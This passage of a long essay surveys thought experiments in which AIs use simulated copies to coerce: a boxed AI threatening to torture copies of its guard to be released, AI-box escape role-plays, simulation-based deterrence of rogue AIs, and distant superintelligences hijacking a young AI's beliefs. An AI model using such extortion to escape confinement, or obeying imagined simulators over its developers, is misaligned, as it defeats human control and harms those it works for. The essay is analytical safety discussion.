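Several commenters argued that Dave should refuse, but their argument works only if he doesn't mind what happens to him if he turns out to be simulated. They pointed out that a simulated Dave can't let the AI out and that the AI can't torture the real Dave. They concluded that only the real Dave's decision matters, so Dave should decide as if he were real. Both premises are true, at least while the AI remains in its box, but when the AI judges each copy separately, a copy's decision affects whether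 that copy is tortured.

Some people say they value only what happens in base reality. A guard with those values can put zero in both cells of the table's right-hand column, and then refusing is plainly better. One commenter said he would stand by this view even if he knew that all but one of the millions of people declaring it were simulations. The position is consistent, but it's hard to believe that many people could hold it with the torture about to start.

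An AI that wants only real paperclips could resist such a threat more easily. Some commenters worried about this asymmetry, because an attacker could use simulated suffering to extort an AI that cares about people but not a paperclip maximizer. Others answered that an attacker could still influence the paperclip maximizer by threatening to destroy paperclips or offering to make some.

### The chance of escape

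A boxed AI may lack the computing power to simulate even one Dave, but it could still commit to running the copies later if it escapes some other way. This reverses an earlier proposal by Rolf Nelson, in which humanity's future AI would simulate rogue AIs to deter them. Copies made after an escape can believe they are in the original conversation, so Dave has to consider that the AI may already have escaped.

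One commenter concluded that the threat in this version is only as credible as the AI's chance of escaping and taking over the world without the guard's help. That chance, e, replaces q in the earlier formulas, so if possible worlds keep their prior weight, Dave's credence in being a copy cannot exceed e. If e is 1%, the torture has to be at least 99 times as bad for him as letting the AI out.

The protection largely disappears if one gives more weight to worlds with more observers like oneself, because the AI can then make up for a small e by promising more copies.

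Dave also has some influence over e. If he destroys the machine and nobody rebuilds it, this AI will have no later opportunity to carry out the threat. A commenter pointed out that other AIs with the same goals might carry it out on its behalf, but then Dave has to believe in them as well.

If Dave merely walks away, e depends partly on the other guards. One reader asked how sure Dave could be that nobody easier to manipulate would come along. If he expects the next guard to give in, the threat becomes more credible, and his own refusal achieves less because it only delays the release. He has little to fear if he expects every guard to refuse, so the AI has good reason to persuade each guard that the others are weak. The commenter who raised the possibility of escape accepted that negotiating could make sense if the chance of escape was high.

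### Doubts about the copies

Dave may also doubt that the AI could have learned enough about him through a text terminal to copy him. Another commenter pointed out that a simulated guard can't compare his life with the real Dave's, so the AI could invent a guard with made-up memories, and that guard would fully believe them.

Elga's indifference principle doesn't cover invented guards, because it applies only to individuals whose experiences match. The AI would need Dave to accept a looser rule, such as one that counts everyone who believes they are guarding a boxed AI. That rule is harder to defend, because it requires Dave to give equal credence to being each of these people, even though their lives differ from his in many ways and he can see the particular details of his own.

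Each copy is talking to a simulated AI that also claims to be running millions of copies. If all those claims were true, the simulations would nest without end, so at some level a copy must be talking to an AI that is running no copies. This is a problem for the case Armstrong asks readers to consider in an added note, in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Such an AI can avoid the problem by saying that a million simulated guards and one real one are receiving this message, which is true whoever hears it.

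Dave could also respond with simulations of his own. One commenter proposed that he resolve to have a friendly superintelligence, if humanity ever builds one, spend a good part of a galaxy's resources simulating guards in exactly his position. It would reward every guard who refused with a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI has only the computers that fit in its box, so most of the guards facing Dave's choice would be in the friendly simulations. This is like Dr. Evil's plan to fill his battlestation with brains in vats, except that Dave's side can expect to have far more computing power than the boxed AI.

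If there are a thousand friendly simulations for every hostile one, a selfish Dave should refuse as long as the torture is no more than a thousand times as bad as the reward is good. The commenter conceded that this won't help someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Dave must also believe that humanity will survive to build the superintelligence and that it will keep his promise, which he is making under pressure while the AI waits for his answer.

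### An AI that already knows the answer

If the AI can make copies of Dave that can't tell whether they are the real Dave, it should also be able to predict him. *When to take one box, when to take two* assumes that such a predictor is right nearly all the time, because it's hard to imagine a simulation that fools the person inside it but predicts the real person's choice only 70% of the time. The AI therefore knows what Dave will say before it speaks to him. If its copies of him refuse and reset the machine, it has no reason to threaten the real Dave, who would do the same. It can try other arguments on the copies until it finds one that works.

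A boxed AI might well find an easier way out than threatening to copy its guard. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore list that threat among the "more speculative" ways to escape. The more practical ones include offering enormous wealth to whoever frees it and claiming that only it can prevent some catastrophe. They also describe experiments in which one person plays the AI and another plays the guard over text chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI five times and Justin Corwin 26 times, and the guard let them out in many of these experiments, but not all. Neither man had simulated copies of anyone to threaten, and it isn't clear what persuaded Yudkowsky's guards because he has not published the conversations.

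Some readers found this selection effect alarming. If the real Dave hears the threat only when he is going to give in, then hearing it for real means he is about to release the AI, however determined he feels. Others found the same effect reassuring, because a guard who would always reset the machine will never hear the threat outside a simulation.

But suppose Dave hears the threat and means to refuse. If the AI only approaches real guards who yield, he must be a copy. He can then press the release button without harming anyone, and doing so will save him from torture. So he decides to press it, even though he could be sure he was a copy only as long as he was going to refuse. Every other copy reasons the same way, so the AI sees that Dave yields and makes the threat to the real Dave, who follows the same reasoning and lets it out.

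This also changes the earlier reply that a copy's button releases nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated chooser's decision determines whether the predictor puts $1 million in the real box. A simulated Dave has a similar influence on base reality if the AI is using him as a test. His button isn't connected to anything, but pressing it shows the AI that the threat works, while refusing means the real Dave never has to face it. So if Dave cares about the outside world, he has a practical reason to refuse even when he is sure he is a copy.

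Dave may not suffer for refusing. Once the AI knows he has refused, it gains nothing by torturing a simulation nobody will hear about, and it could use the computing power for its next attempt. But an AI that has committed itself to the torture, or that always does what it says, will go ahead anyway. Vice suggests that a guard may be able to resist only by adopting a policy of ignoring certain kinds of blackmail, which he must follow even when the AI will carry out its threat.

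### Does copying move the person?

Alexander published his retelling on April Fools' Day 2018, as part of an openly speculative argument about God. He first gives the usual explanation for the guard's obedience, that the real guard is unsure whether he is the original or a copy.

Alexander then suggests a more metaphysical explanation. If consciousness is a mathematical object, two copies of the same consciousness may be impossible. An exact copy of Dave's brain would then leave a single stream of experience running in two places. With a million simulations, it would run in a million and one places. If the AI then made the simulations slightly different from the real Dave, the stream would divide, and 99.9999% of Dave would end up in the simulations. Alexander calls the method "capture" because the AI takes the guard's consciousness piece by piece while his body stays at the terminal.

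Alexander uses the idea again in the same essay, where he imagines a superintelligence, spread across many universes, that simulates a thousand copies of a person at the moment of death. Most of the person's consciousness would already be in the simulation when the body died, so they would carry on there.

The first reader to comment, writing as RavenclawPrefect, thought this gave consciousness too much mystical power. On this view, if somebody built an atom-for-atom replica of you on the Moon, you would immediately become half as conscious on Earth. If anyone could detect the change, a friend near Alpha Centauri could send messages faster than light by creating and destroying replicas. If the change is undetectable even to the person it happens to, it's hard to say what Dave has lost when 99.9999% of him is gone and he feels exactly as he did before.

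Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, addresses the underlying question, which is whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two. The physical facts don't settle it, since everyone agrees that there are two lumps of matter going through the same process. *Quantity of experience* argues for two experiences. On that view, the AI creates a million new people when it copies Dave, and he stays entirely where he was. (Bostrom does allow for fractions of an experience, but in cases such as a computation running on unreliable components.)

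The single-stream view would also weaken the AI's first threat. If identical brains share one experience, torturing a million copies in exactly the same way causes no more pain than torturing one, so the AI would have to vary the tortures for the extra copies to add pain. Alexander's figure also assumes that the stream divides in proportion to the number of places where it is running, which isn't obviously true of a single experience.

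None of this affects the choice in the table. If Bostrom is right, a million and one separate people remember being Dave, and each should be 99.9999% confident that he is simulated if he accepts the indifference principle and believes the AI. The number is the same as Alexander's, but here it measures how sure Dave should be about who he is. He can believe that the real Dave is wholly outside the box and still not know whether he is the real Dave.

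For the threat to work on a human guard, he has to accept that a copy could have experiences like his. *Killing Science Fiction* (2019) considers a similar threat, in which a psychopath says he has made an exact physical copy of you and will torture it unless you pay a large ransom. According to the paper, you should pay unless you are absolutely sure that you aren't the copy. But the problem disappears if conscious states can't be copied, and the paper points out that someone can believe that everything is physical without believing that conscious states can be copied. If Dave were certain that they can't be, he could be sure that he was real, but even a small doubt would leave him open to a severe enough threat.

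An AI in Dave's position could not easily make this argument. According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), it is hard to see how an AI agent could be right to respond that its present experience is real consciousness and therefore can't be a simulation. Developers routinely test and simulate such agents, and the agents can't tell these tests and simulations from real use. An agent might know all about the simulations and have a fairly complete picture of the world in which they run, yet still be unsure whether it is in one.

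## One AI simulating another

Three years before Armstrong's post, Rolf Nelson proposed using simulations to protect people from an AI. He sent the idea to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine that only two futures were possible. In the first, somebody invents a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the second, somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson asked whether readers could do anything about the second future, supposing they could do nothing to make the first more likely.

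His answer was to promise publicly what he would do if the friendly AI arrived. In about 2050, Nelson would ask it to copy the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and to run the copy until it thought it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy chose to destroy humanity, Nelson would shut it down before it finished C. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish C in some harmless way. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise on the internet, and it couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy in 2050.

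The rogue AI's goal makes this promise easy to keep. The digits of C are the same in a simulation as in base reality, so the copy can get what it wants inside the simulation. An AI that wanted real paperclips would need a reward in base reality, which Matolcsi offers in his 2024 revival of the idea.

Dr. Evil and his duplicate live in the same world, and so do Dave and his copies, but Nelson's rogue AI and its copy exist in different possible futures. In the future with the real rogue AI, nobody builds the friendly AI that would do the copying. Elga's indifference principle doesn't cover this case, so the rogue AI has to judge how likely the future with the friendly AI was. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, sees this as the weak point, because the rogue AI may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that Nelson would be around to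 give the instructions.

Nelson then added a second-order promise. In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best on a rogue AI, and he would act as if he had made it. A rogue AI much cleverer than Nelson might be able to work out what that promise was. On the blog where he also published *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson called his second-order promise the Open Promise and set limits on it. Keeping it must take no more than about 0.001% of humanity's later resources, and nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical, such as breaking a future rule against inflicting pain on simulated beings. In return, the promise would only have to help a little, for example by lowering the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

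### How much doubt the plan needs

Nelson used a puzzle about two inventors, Alice and Bob, to work out how unsure the rogue AI has to be. Both offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a selfish AI by mistake, but nobody can tell which, and a coin toss decides who gets to build. Nelson's solution is for both to announce, before the toss, that any friendly AI they build will simulate the selfish AI the other might have built.

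The selfish AI wants only a reward signal. If it is real, it can take over the world, disregard everyone else and expect a reward of 1. If it takes over but leaves people reasonable freedom, it can expect 0.999. The friendly AI will give a copy 0.999 if it shows this restraint and shut it off if it doesn't. If s is again the AI's credence in being a copy, the expected reward is 1 − s for ruthlessness and 0.999 for restraint. Restraint is therefore better as long as s is above 0.001.

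To find s, Nelson assumes that the selfish AI is a limited version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers the programs that could have produced its observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Two programs matter here. Both describe the same world up to the coin toss, and they differ mainly in how they pick out the AI whose observations they predict. One contains an instruction like "find the first powerful AI", and the other an instruction like "find the second", meaning the copy that the friendly AI made. Ten extra bits reduce a program's weight about a thousandfold, so the AI will show restraint unless the program that describes it as a copy is more than about ten bits longer than the other. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of copies, so one is enough.

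The friendly AI has to remain predictable to the selfish one, because this version of AIXI assigns zero reward to any future it cannot compute. Otherwise, the selfish AI will disregard the case in which it is a copy. If the selfish AI's designers had scaled its rewards from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, it would seek out futures it couldn't compute. Whether the plan works on a particular AI can therefore depend on a detail that its designers chose for some other reason.

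Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, though he believed its chances weren't negligible. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its creators might have given it an axiom that their world is real, or it might have a goal of never giving in to manipulation. It might also make many simulated copies of itself, which is Dr. Evil's defense in the brain race. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such an argument in their own lives. When he found Elga's paper, he guessed that Elga, if honest, would say he wouldn't surrender either. But the plan only requires that a rogue AI might reason differently from people.

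Nelson also noticed that an AI immune to the plan may be easier to catch in another way. If it can't take seriously the idea that it is in a simulation, people can put it in one and watch it misbehave. But he thought there may be AIs on which neither method works.

### Anthropic capture and a message to future AIs

In Bostrom's anthropic capture, from 2014, the AI concludes for itself that simulators may be watching, so no one needs to make a promise. Bostrom classes this as an incentive method of control, which arranges an AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest.

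The same doubt can also undermine an incentive method. In a summary of Bostrom's chapter, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes an AI that wants only secret strings of numbers, which its owners hand out one at a time. The owners ensure that the risk of losing the next string is at least 2% if the AI cheats and below 1% if it cooperates. Bostrom says one reason this might fail is that the AI is unsure whether it is in a simulation. Presumably, an AI with such doubts may care more about pleasing a simulator than about pleasing the people who seem to own it.

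An AI in this position has to guess what its simulators want. Turchin tries to tell it in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text written mainly for AIs that have begun to improve themselves but are not yet superintelligent. He expects such an AI to read everything people have written about AI. The text contains dozens of arguments for sparing humanity, and one of them is a stronger form of Nelson's. A friendly AI could simulate every plausible kind of young rogue AI in enormous numbers, and switch off or punish the ones that don't behave benevolently. Turchin suggests that this friendly AI could be anywhere in the universe. He adds that a rogue AI that was only pretending to be friendly might run the same tests on other rogue AIs to keep up the pretense.

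Turchin asks for more than Nelson did, because he wants the AI to act as a fully benevolent AI would, not just spare humanity. He still thinks this would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources. For an AI that controls a galaxy, a millionth would be about the energy of 100,000 stars.

He compares the share of resources the AI would give up by being benevolent with the risk of failing a test. He estimates a probability of at least 50% that the AI is in a simulation, at least 10% that the simulation is testing its behavior, and at least 10% that the test is mainly about whether it harms its creators. The product is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the share the AI would give up. All three numbers are guesses. The comparison also assumes that an AI that fails a test loses everything it would otherwise have had, but a simulated AI would not have had a real galaxy.

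Commenting on an early draft, Donald Hobson similarly objected that a rogue AI that values only base reality will act as if it is real. Turchin has two main replies. The first is that a real AI may have real observers, such as aliens or other AIs on Earth, who will refuse to deal with an AI that has betrayed its creators. The second is that developers may test an AI in a simulation before they release it, so a copy that misbehaves will never act in the real world. The second reply seems better to me, because even a simulated AI would then have a stake in base reality. But it doesn't help Nelson's original plan, because a friendly AI in 2050 would have no reason to release a copy of a rogue AI, however well the copy had behaved.

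Turchin also wants the evidence of a simulation to be weak, because he thinks an AI with proof that it was being watched would only pretend to be benevolent. He offers the AI a few coincidences as hints, such as the Sun and the Moon looking the same size from Earth. Pretending is a problem if the aim is to find out what the AI is really like, but it is enough for deterrence as long as the AI never becomes sure that it can stop. Turchin suggests that simulators could mislead an AI about its own age and power, so that even one that seems to have conquered a galaxy can't be certain the test is over. He also asks developers to nest their test simulations and choose the number of levels at random, so that an AI that broke out of one would have to wonder whether it was in another.

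### The hostile form

Yudkowsky credits Nelson with the idea of using simulations to change which environment an AI thinks it is most likely in. In Yudkowsky's own version, a distant superintelligence targets a newly built AI without ever contacting it.

This attacker may not even have to threaten anyone. Yudkowsky's main example is an AI designed to do what its programmers really want. To find out what they want, the AI has to model the people who cause the keystrokes it receives. If it concludes that it is probably in a simulation, it will attribute the keystrokes to something the simulator set up, so the simulator can determine what the AI believes its programmers want. The AI can then obey the attacker while believing that it is serving its programmers. This doesn't depend on the size of the punishment, T, but only on the AI having a high enough credence that it is a copy.

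Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three things are true of the target:

1. It reasons about the physical causes of its observations, and so considers that a computer somewhere else might be producing them.
2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories, and that they care what happens in the part of the universe that it will be able to affect.
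3. Its preferences are of a kind that an attacker can redirect by changing its beliefs about its environment.

An agent with a logical decision theory chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in the mind of someone predicting it. Such a superintelligence will treat its decision to run copies as if it also controlled the young AI's prediction of that decision. If the young AI models the superintelligence well, it will see that this gives the superintelligence a reason to run copies.

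Yudkowsky says the harm comes from the young AI's own model of the superintelligence. An AI is therefore safe from this attack if it never thinks about distant superintelligences, or thinks about them too crudely to predict what they would do. Yudkowsky recommends keeping AIs from thinking about them at all, except for a fully autonomous AI that has to run things by itself. He also suggests setting alarms that go off when an AI starts to imagine superintelligences planning to hack it, and making the most dangerous actions depend on a direct signal from a human, since a distant attacker can influence the AI's beliefs but can't press a switch in its laboratory. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had raised the problem earlier, replied that trying to stop a sophisticated AI from having such thoughts seemed futile.

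Running the copies takes few resources compared with what the real AI may later control, because the superintelligence only has to simulate the young AI until it decides, which may be well before it is powerful. Bluffing would take even fewer resources, but in the discussion below the article Yudkowsky argues that if an AI is good at detecting bluffs, its attacker would just actually run the copies. The AI would then be right to believe that millions of copies exist, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs wouldn't protect it.

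The attacker has to know what kinds of AI other civilizations build. *Our Reality*, a blog post whose thesis is that we are probably living in a paperclip maximizer's simulation, argues that a superintelligence might study this anyway. An AI expanding through space would want to know what rivals it was likely to meet, so that it could decide what share of its resources to put into weapons and look for trades in advance. It might therefore simulate many civilizations up to the point where they build a superintelligence. Simulating the superintelligence itself could be dangerous, and rivals might regard it as a hostile act. One reader doubted that these simulations would need much detail, since engineers can simulate an airplane without simulating its molecules.

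A simulator who only wants a forecast will let the young AI behave naturally and won't reward or punish it. Simulations like this give an AI a reason to doubt that it is in base reality, but no reason to obey anyone.

### Two simulators with opposite demands

If one superintelligence can gain from this attack, so can others, and they may want different things. None of these writers gives a numerical example of such a contest, so the one here is only an illustration.

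A young AI is about to decide whether to dismantle a planet or preserve it. Superintelligence A wants it to dismantle the planet and runs N_A simulated copies of it. Superintelligence B wants it to preserve the planet and runs N_B copies. All the copies must know about both demands, because a copy that had heard only from A could not be mistaken for a target that had heard from A and B. If the target gives equal credence to being each of these individuals, the odds that it is one of A's copies, one of B's copies or the original are

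N_A : N_B : 1.

If A runs three million copies of the target and B runs one million, the target is 75% sure that A is simulating it and 25% sure that B is. The chance that it is in base reality is one in 4,000,001.

Now let T_A be the punishment A inflicts on a copy that preserves the planet, and T_B the punishment B inflicts on a copy that dismantles it. Let D be how much the target would prefer, in base reality, to preserve the planet. If the target is self-interested and considers only the effects of its own choice, it should dismantle the planet when

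N_A × T_A > N_B × T_B + D.

Each punishment counts once for every copy, but the target's own preference counts only once. Unless D is enormous, A's and B's threats determine the decision. If their punishments are equally severe, the rival with more copies wins. If B has a third as many copies as A, it can still win by threatening a punishment more than three times as severe.

If the punishments are equal and the rivals take turns to outdo each other, the contest might go like this.

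| A's copies | B's copies | Credence that A is simulating it | Credence that B is simulating it | The target obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 99.9999% | 0% | A |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | B |
| 4,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 66.7% | 33.3% | A |
| 4,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | B |

This is the brain race again, but with two outsiders competing over somebody else's decision. Each uses computing to run its copies, and the loser gets nothing in return. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction. Suppose that winning is worth as much to each rival as the computing needed to run a trillion copies, and that neither can see what the other is doing. No fixed number of copies is a good choice, since a rival who predicted it could run one more. In the standard solution, each rival picks a number at random between zero and a trillion. Each runs half a trillion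 copies on average, so together they use as much computing as the prize is worth, and each has an expected gain of zero.

The rival that cares more about winning does better. If winning is worth half as much to B as to A, B will stay out of the contest half the time. A's expected net gain is then half of what winning is worth to it, while B's is still zero.

All this supposes that the target knows how many copies there are, or can predict it. In practice the target can't see either rival's computers, so it has to work out how a contest between two far more intelligent minds would end. It may decide that it has no idea. If it then expects the two threats to be about equally large, they cancel, and D decides the matter after all. A target caught between evenly matched rivals can do what it wanted to do in the first place. (It can also do so if it has rebuilt itself to ignore threats, in which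 case both rivals have wasted their computing.)

Turchin considers the objection that an AI reading his message might equally imagine simulators who want it to kill everyone. People often object in the same way to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God because the possible reward is so great. For every god who rewards worship, one can imagine another who punishes it. Turchin replies that the AI's two options are not symmetrical, because killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares humanity can change its mind later. This is a good reason to wait, and it would carry some weight even if there were no simulators. But it doesn't show that simulators who want humanity alive outnumber those who want the opposite.

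### Outnumbering the hostile side

Turchin makes a separate argument about the numbers, based on what each side stands to lose. He imagines a "measure war" ("measure" here is roughly the number of copies) between a friendly AI and a rogue AI. The friendly AI tests copies of the young rogue AI in simulations. To become confident that it wasn't in one of these simulations, the rogue AI would have to arrange for even more copies of itself that nobody was testing, which Turchin thinks would mean simulating whole civilizations billions of times. It could instead behave well, which would take less than a millionth of its resources. The friendly AI cares about human lives above everything, so it would use an astronomical amount of resources to win.

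The auction gives the same answer. If both sides had equal resources, and the friendly AI was willing to use all of its own while the rogue AI had only a millionth as much at stake, the rogue AI would compete about one time in a million. The rogue AI also has to decide while it is young and has few computers, whereas the friendly AI can run its copies much later, using the resources of a galaxy. However, the friendly AI must eventually exist, and the rogue AI must believe that it will.

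A second paper, Turchin's *Back to the Future*, makes the contest look much harder. It applies the method to people whom a hostile AI is torturing. The aim is to rescue the victims rather than influence a decision, but the two sides still compete to make more copies. At each moment, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of the victim as they would be a moment later, with the same memories but the pain gone or much reduced. Turchin thinks the victim should then be about 99.9% confident of being one of these copies next. Even one copy at a time would be enough, because after ten rounds the chance of still being with the torturer would be 1 in 1,024.

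This depends on a view of personal identity in which anyone who remembers being the victim is a continuation of the victim. If that view is wrong, the benevolent AI has created a thousand relieved people who remember being in pain, while the original still suffers as much as before. A contest over an AI's decision requires a weaker assumption, because the target only has to be unsure who it is now and doesn't need a theory of who it will be next.

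The hostile AI can respond by making more copies. Turchin expects it to lose, because he assumes that hostile AIs are rare and that benevolent ones have perhaps a million times as much computing power between them. He also thinks hostile AIs may be unable to work together, since they may be evil for different reasons. But he thinks a single hostile AI could succeed by choosing one victim at random and spending all the resources of its observable universe on that person. The benevolent AIs would have to protect everybody, because they wouldn't know whom it had chosen.

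Attackers would have the same advantage in a contest over young AIs. If there are a billion kinds of AI a superintelligence might want to control, it can pick one and run a trillion copies of it. A defender who doesn't know which kind it picked must run more than a trillion copies of each, which is over a billion times as many in total. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin asks future friendly AIs to spend a small part of their resources on simulating rogue AIs. In *Back to the Future*, where the enemy fights back, he says winning would take almost all the resources of the observable universe, and the benevolent AIs might still lose.

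### Why rivals might bargain

Two equal rivals who can expect to gain nothing from a bidding war would both do better under almost any agreement. For example, they could agree to run no copies, let the young AI preserve half the planet and dismantle the rest, and save the computing power they would have wasted.

*The Hour I First Believed* describes a more thorough kind of agreement, which Alexander calls a values handshake. In its example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. Both AIs can work out in advance that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a fight, so fighting would be a waste. They replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This is better than dividing the territory, because the new AI can use each resource for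 whichever product it suits best and can present a united front to any third party.

Superintelligences that are out of contact would have to agree through simulations of each other. Alexander's model for this is acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each have a perfect simulation of the other. Each thinks of the terms it would like, checks in its simulation whether the other would accept and keep them, and then acts on the deal. Heinen (2022) argues that acausal trade as Alexander describes it is impossible, whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. Perfect simulations, at least, face an obvious difficulty, because a perfect simulation of a rival has to include the rival's simulation of you, which includes your simulation of the rival, and so on without end. The parties would have to cut this short by reasoning about each other in general terms, and then they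 could make mistakes.

Turchin also recommends that AIs merge, with each one's goals counting in proportion to the resources it brings. He thinks this can happen only if all of them use a cooperative decision theory and know that the others do too. He hopes his text will help, since every AI that reads it will know that the others have read it.

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* (Alexander, 2017), a short story written about five years earlier, depicts how such a negotiation might go. An AI, 9-tsiak, wakes up near the center of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. Within milliseconds it calculates that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one will destroy it. It therefore walls off part of its mind and simulates the rival it most fears. 9-tsiak opens the negotiation by threatening to build weapons that would ruin a large region of space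 unless the rival lets it keep some territory.

The simulated Older Brother replies that he is frightened too. He may be the oldest superintelligence, but he had no way of knowing this when he woke up, so he spent his first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. Neither knows which of them is stronger, and both would be safer if every superintelligence promised to protect the weaker ones it met. 9-tsiak agrees. Older Brother then asks it to spare any civilization that might one day build a superintelligence, and says that if he exists he will destroy any AI that has not made this commitment. 9-tsiak agrees again, and Older Brother shuts himself down. In 2114, a man asks Earth's own superintelligence why aliens never colonized the planet. The superintelligence, which has existed for only sixty years, answers that it was responsible.

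The bargain works because 9-tsiak doesn't know its own position, much as a copied agent doesn't know whether it is the original. Older Brother isn't trying to make 9-tsiak think it is in a simulation, though. One reader of the story objected that this ignorance has limits, because an AI considering the pact already exists and nothing it does now can prevent its own creation. Such an AI might do best to make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer every civilization that hasn't built one yet.

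Another reader pointed out that some AIs would rather gamble than compromise. An AI that values every paperclip equally will prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe of paperclips to the certainty of half a universe. That is true if fighting uses up no resources. In a bidding war, the rivals spend resources on their copies whether they win or lose, and two equal rivals would end up with nothing on average, so even this AI should accept the half.

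The more damage the weaker side can do, the better the deal it gets. A third reader imagined two civilizations negotiating over their star systems. If the weaker one could destroy 99% of the stronger one's systems, they might settle on equal shares. If it could destroy only its own systems, the stronger one could probably extort some of them. If it couldn't destroy anything quickly, it could only enjoy its systems until the stronger one arrived.

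In a contest of copies, the damage is the computing that one side forces the other to use. Suppose B can run only a million copies and A can run billions. If their punishments are equally severe, A can be sure of winning by running slightly more than a million. A should therefore offer B no more than the computing for those copies is worth, which is very little if copies take as little computing as Yudkowsky thinks.

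An agreement of this kind would be bad for the young AI. As long as A and B are evenly matched, their threats cancel out and the young AI can follow its own preference. Once they agree on what they want, they can both make the same demand.

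## Could the target tell that it is not simulated?

The young AI caught between A and B could ignore both if it knew it was real, and a capable AI may have evidence of this that a human guard lacks. It might learn from experience that it keeps turning out to be real, reason that nobody could have guessed its design well enough to simulate it, or notice something about the world that no simulator could fake. How much this evidence helps depends on whether the attacker is the AI's own developers, a later civilization with superintelligent help, or a distant superintelligence that has never met it.

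### Learning from false alarms

Paul Christiano (2015), commenting on Yudkowsky's account of the attack by a distant superintelligence, divides the problem into a weak regime and a strong one. In the weak regime, the AI makes a small number of mistakes because of what it believes about simulations. Its operators can correct each one with a direct signal, which limits the total damage. But an AI may contain many separate prediction systems, which can all make the same mistake at once and repeat it until a person steps in, so the designers have to ensure that a few such mistakes can't do serious harm. Christiano thinks engineers will face a similar constraint anyway, for more ordinary reasons.

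In the strong regime, the AI is about 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and it could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano says this would be dire, but he considers it a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should have learned that it isn't in one.

How quickly the AI could learn that it is not simulated depends on how often a simulator would visibly interfere with its decisions. An AI that is 99.999% confident it is a copy puts the odds at about 100,000 to 1. If a simulator would interfere at half of the AI's decisions, each decision without interference halves those odds, and after 17 of them the AI should think it is probably real. If a simulator would interfere at only one decision in a hundred, the AI needs about 1,150 decisions without interference. If a simulator would interfere only at the one decision it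 cares about, the AI learns nothing from earlier decisions, because they would have looked the same in a simulation.

Yudkowsky doubts that this is an error, since the attacker may really run the copies. Suppose the attacker runs a million copies up to each of the AI's first hundred important decisions, and each copy remembers the earlier decisions. At the hundredth decision, a million and one individuals remember 99 occasions on which nothing strange happened, and only one of them is real. If they all conclude that they aren't in a simulation, a million of them are wrong.

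Christiano replies that giving equal weight to every observer is itself a critical learning failure, and that calling such beliefs true or false takes too much philosophy for granted. This is a good reply from a designer's point of view. Only the real AI's mistakes affect base reality, and the real AI makes a mistake every time it counts its copies, so a designer who judges learning methods by how well the real AI predicts will choose one that doesn't count them. The reply is less comforting to an AI that cares what happens to itself, since it may be one of the million copies.

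Christiano also points out that AIXI, the ideal agent in Nelson's calculation, doesn't count observers in this way, and that some of the predictors it considers are quite simple and reject the simulation argument. He leaves open whether AIXI would end up 50% or 99.999% confident that it was in a simulation, but he expects its confidence to stay below a figure with more than twenty nines. This matters because a predictor that starts with very little weight can still overtake its rivals. For example, a predictor that rejects the argument might start with a millionth of a rival's weight. If it predicts every event correctly while the rival gives each event only a 50% chance, it will catch up after twenty events. Christiano thought that the learning techniques of the time probably wouldn't produce extreme confidence in the simulation argument either.

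An AI can learn from its mistakes only when it has repeated chances to make them. A distant superintelligence that keeps interfering with the AI's everyday work will give it many such chances. But a rogue AI decides only once whether to kill everyone, just as Dave decides only once whether to press the button. When the simulators are the AI's developers, learning can even work in their favor. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* describes and rejects a plan to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times before the real release. Each false release would teach the AI to expect later releases to be false too.

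### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's proposal, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (September 2024), is aimed at an AI that gets only one decision. It describes a future in which humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human values and spreads through much of the universe. The superintelligence spends a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, it can set aside real planets, let life evolve on them, and watch through tiny robots.

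When a rogue AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators observe what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and then to change its own code so that it will leave the people on Earth alive and free for at least a billion years. After that, it can start conquering the rest of the universe. Matolcsi lists the numbers of real planets he would give in return.

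| What the AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone | 10 planets, less a deduction for anyone it killed while taking over |
| Also improves the Earth in ways that the simulators approve of and the inhabitants don't really mind | 10 more planets |
| Permanently leaves only some people alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but keeps their minds running on computers | 2 planets |
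| Harms the humans without need, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has changed its code | No planets, and at best a server to run on |

An AI that cares mainly about its own survival would get a different offer. If it builds a successor that shares human values and hands over power, the simulators will guarantee its survival. If it only spares the humans, it has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it does neither, at most 25%.

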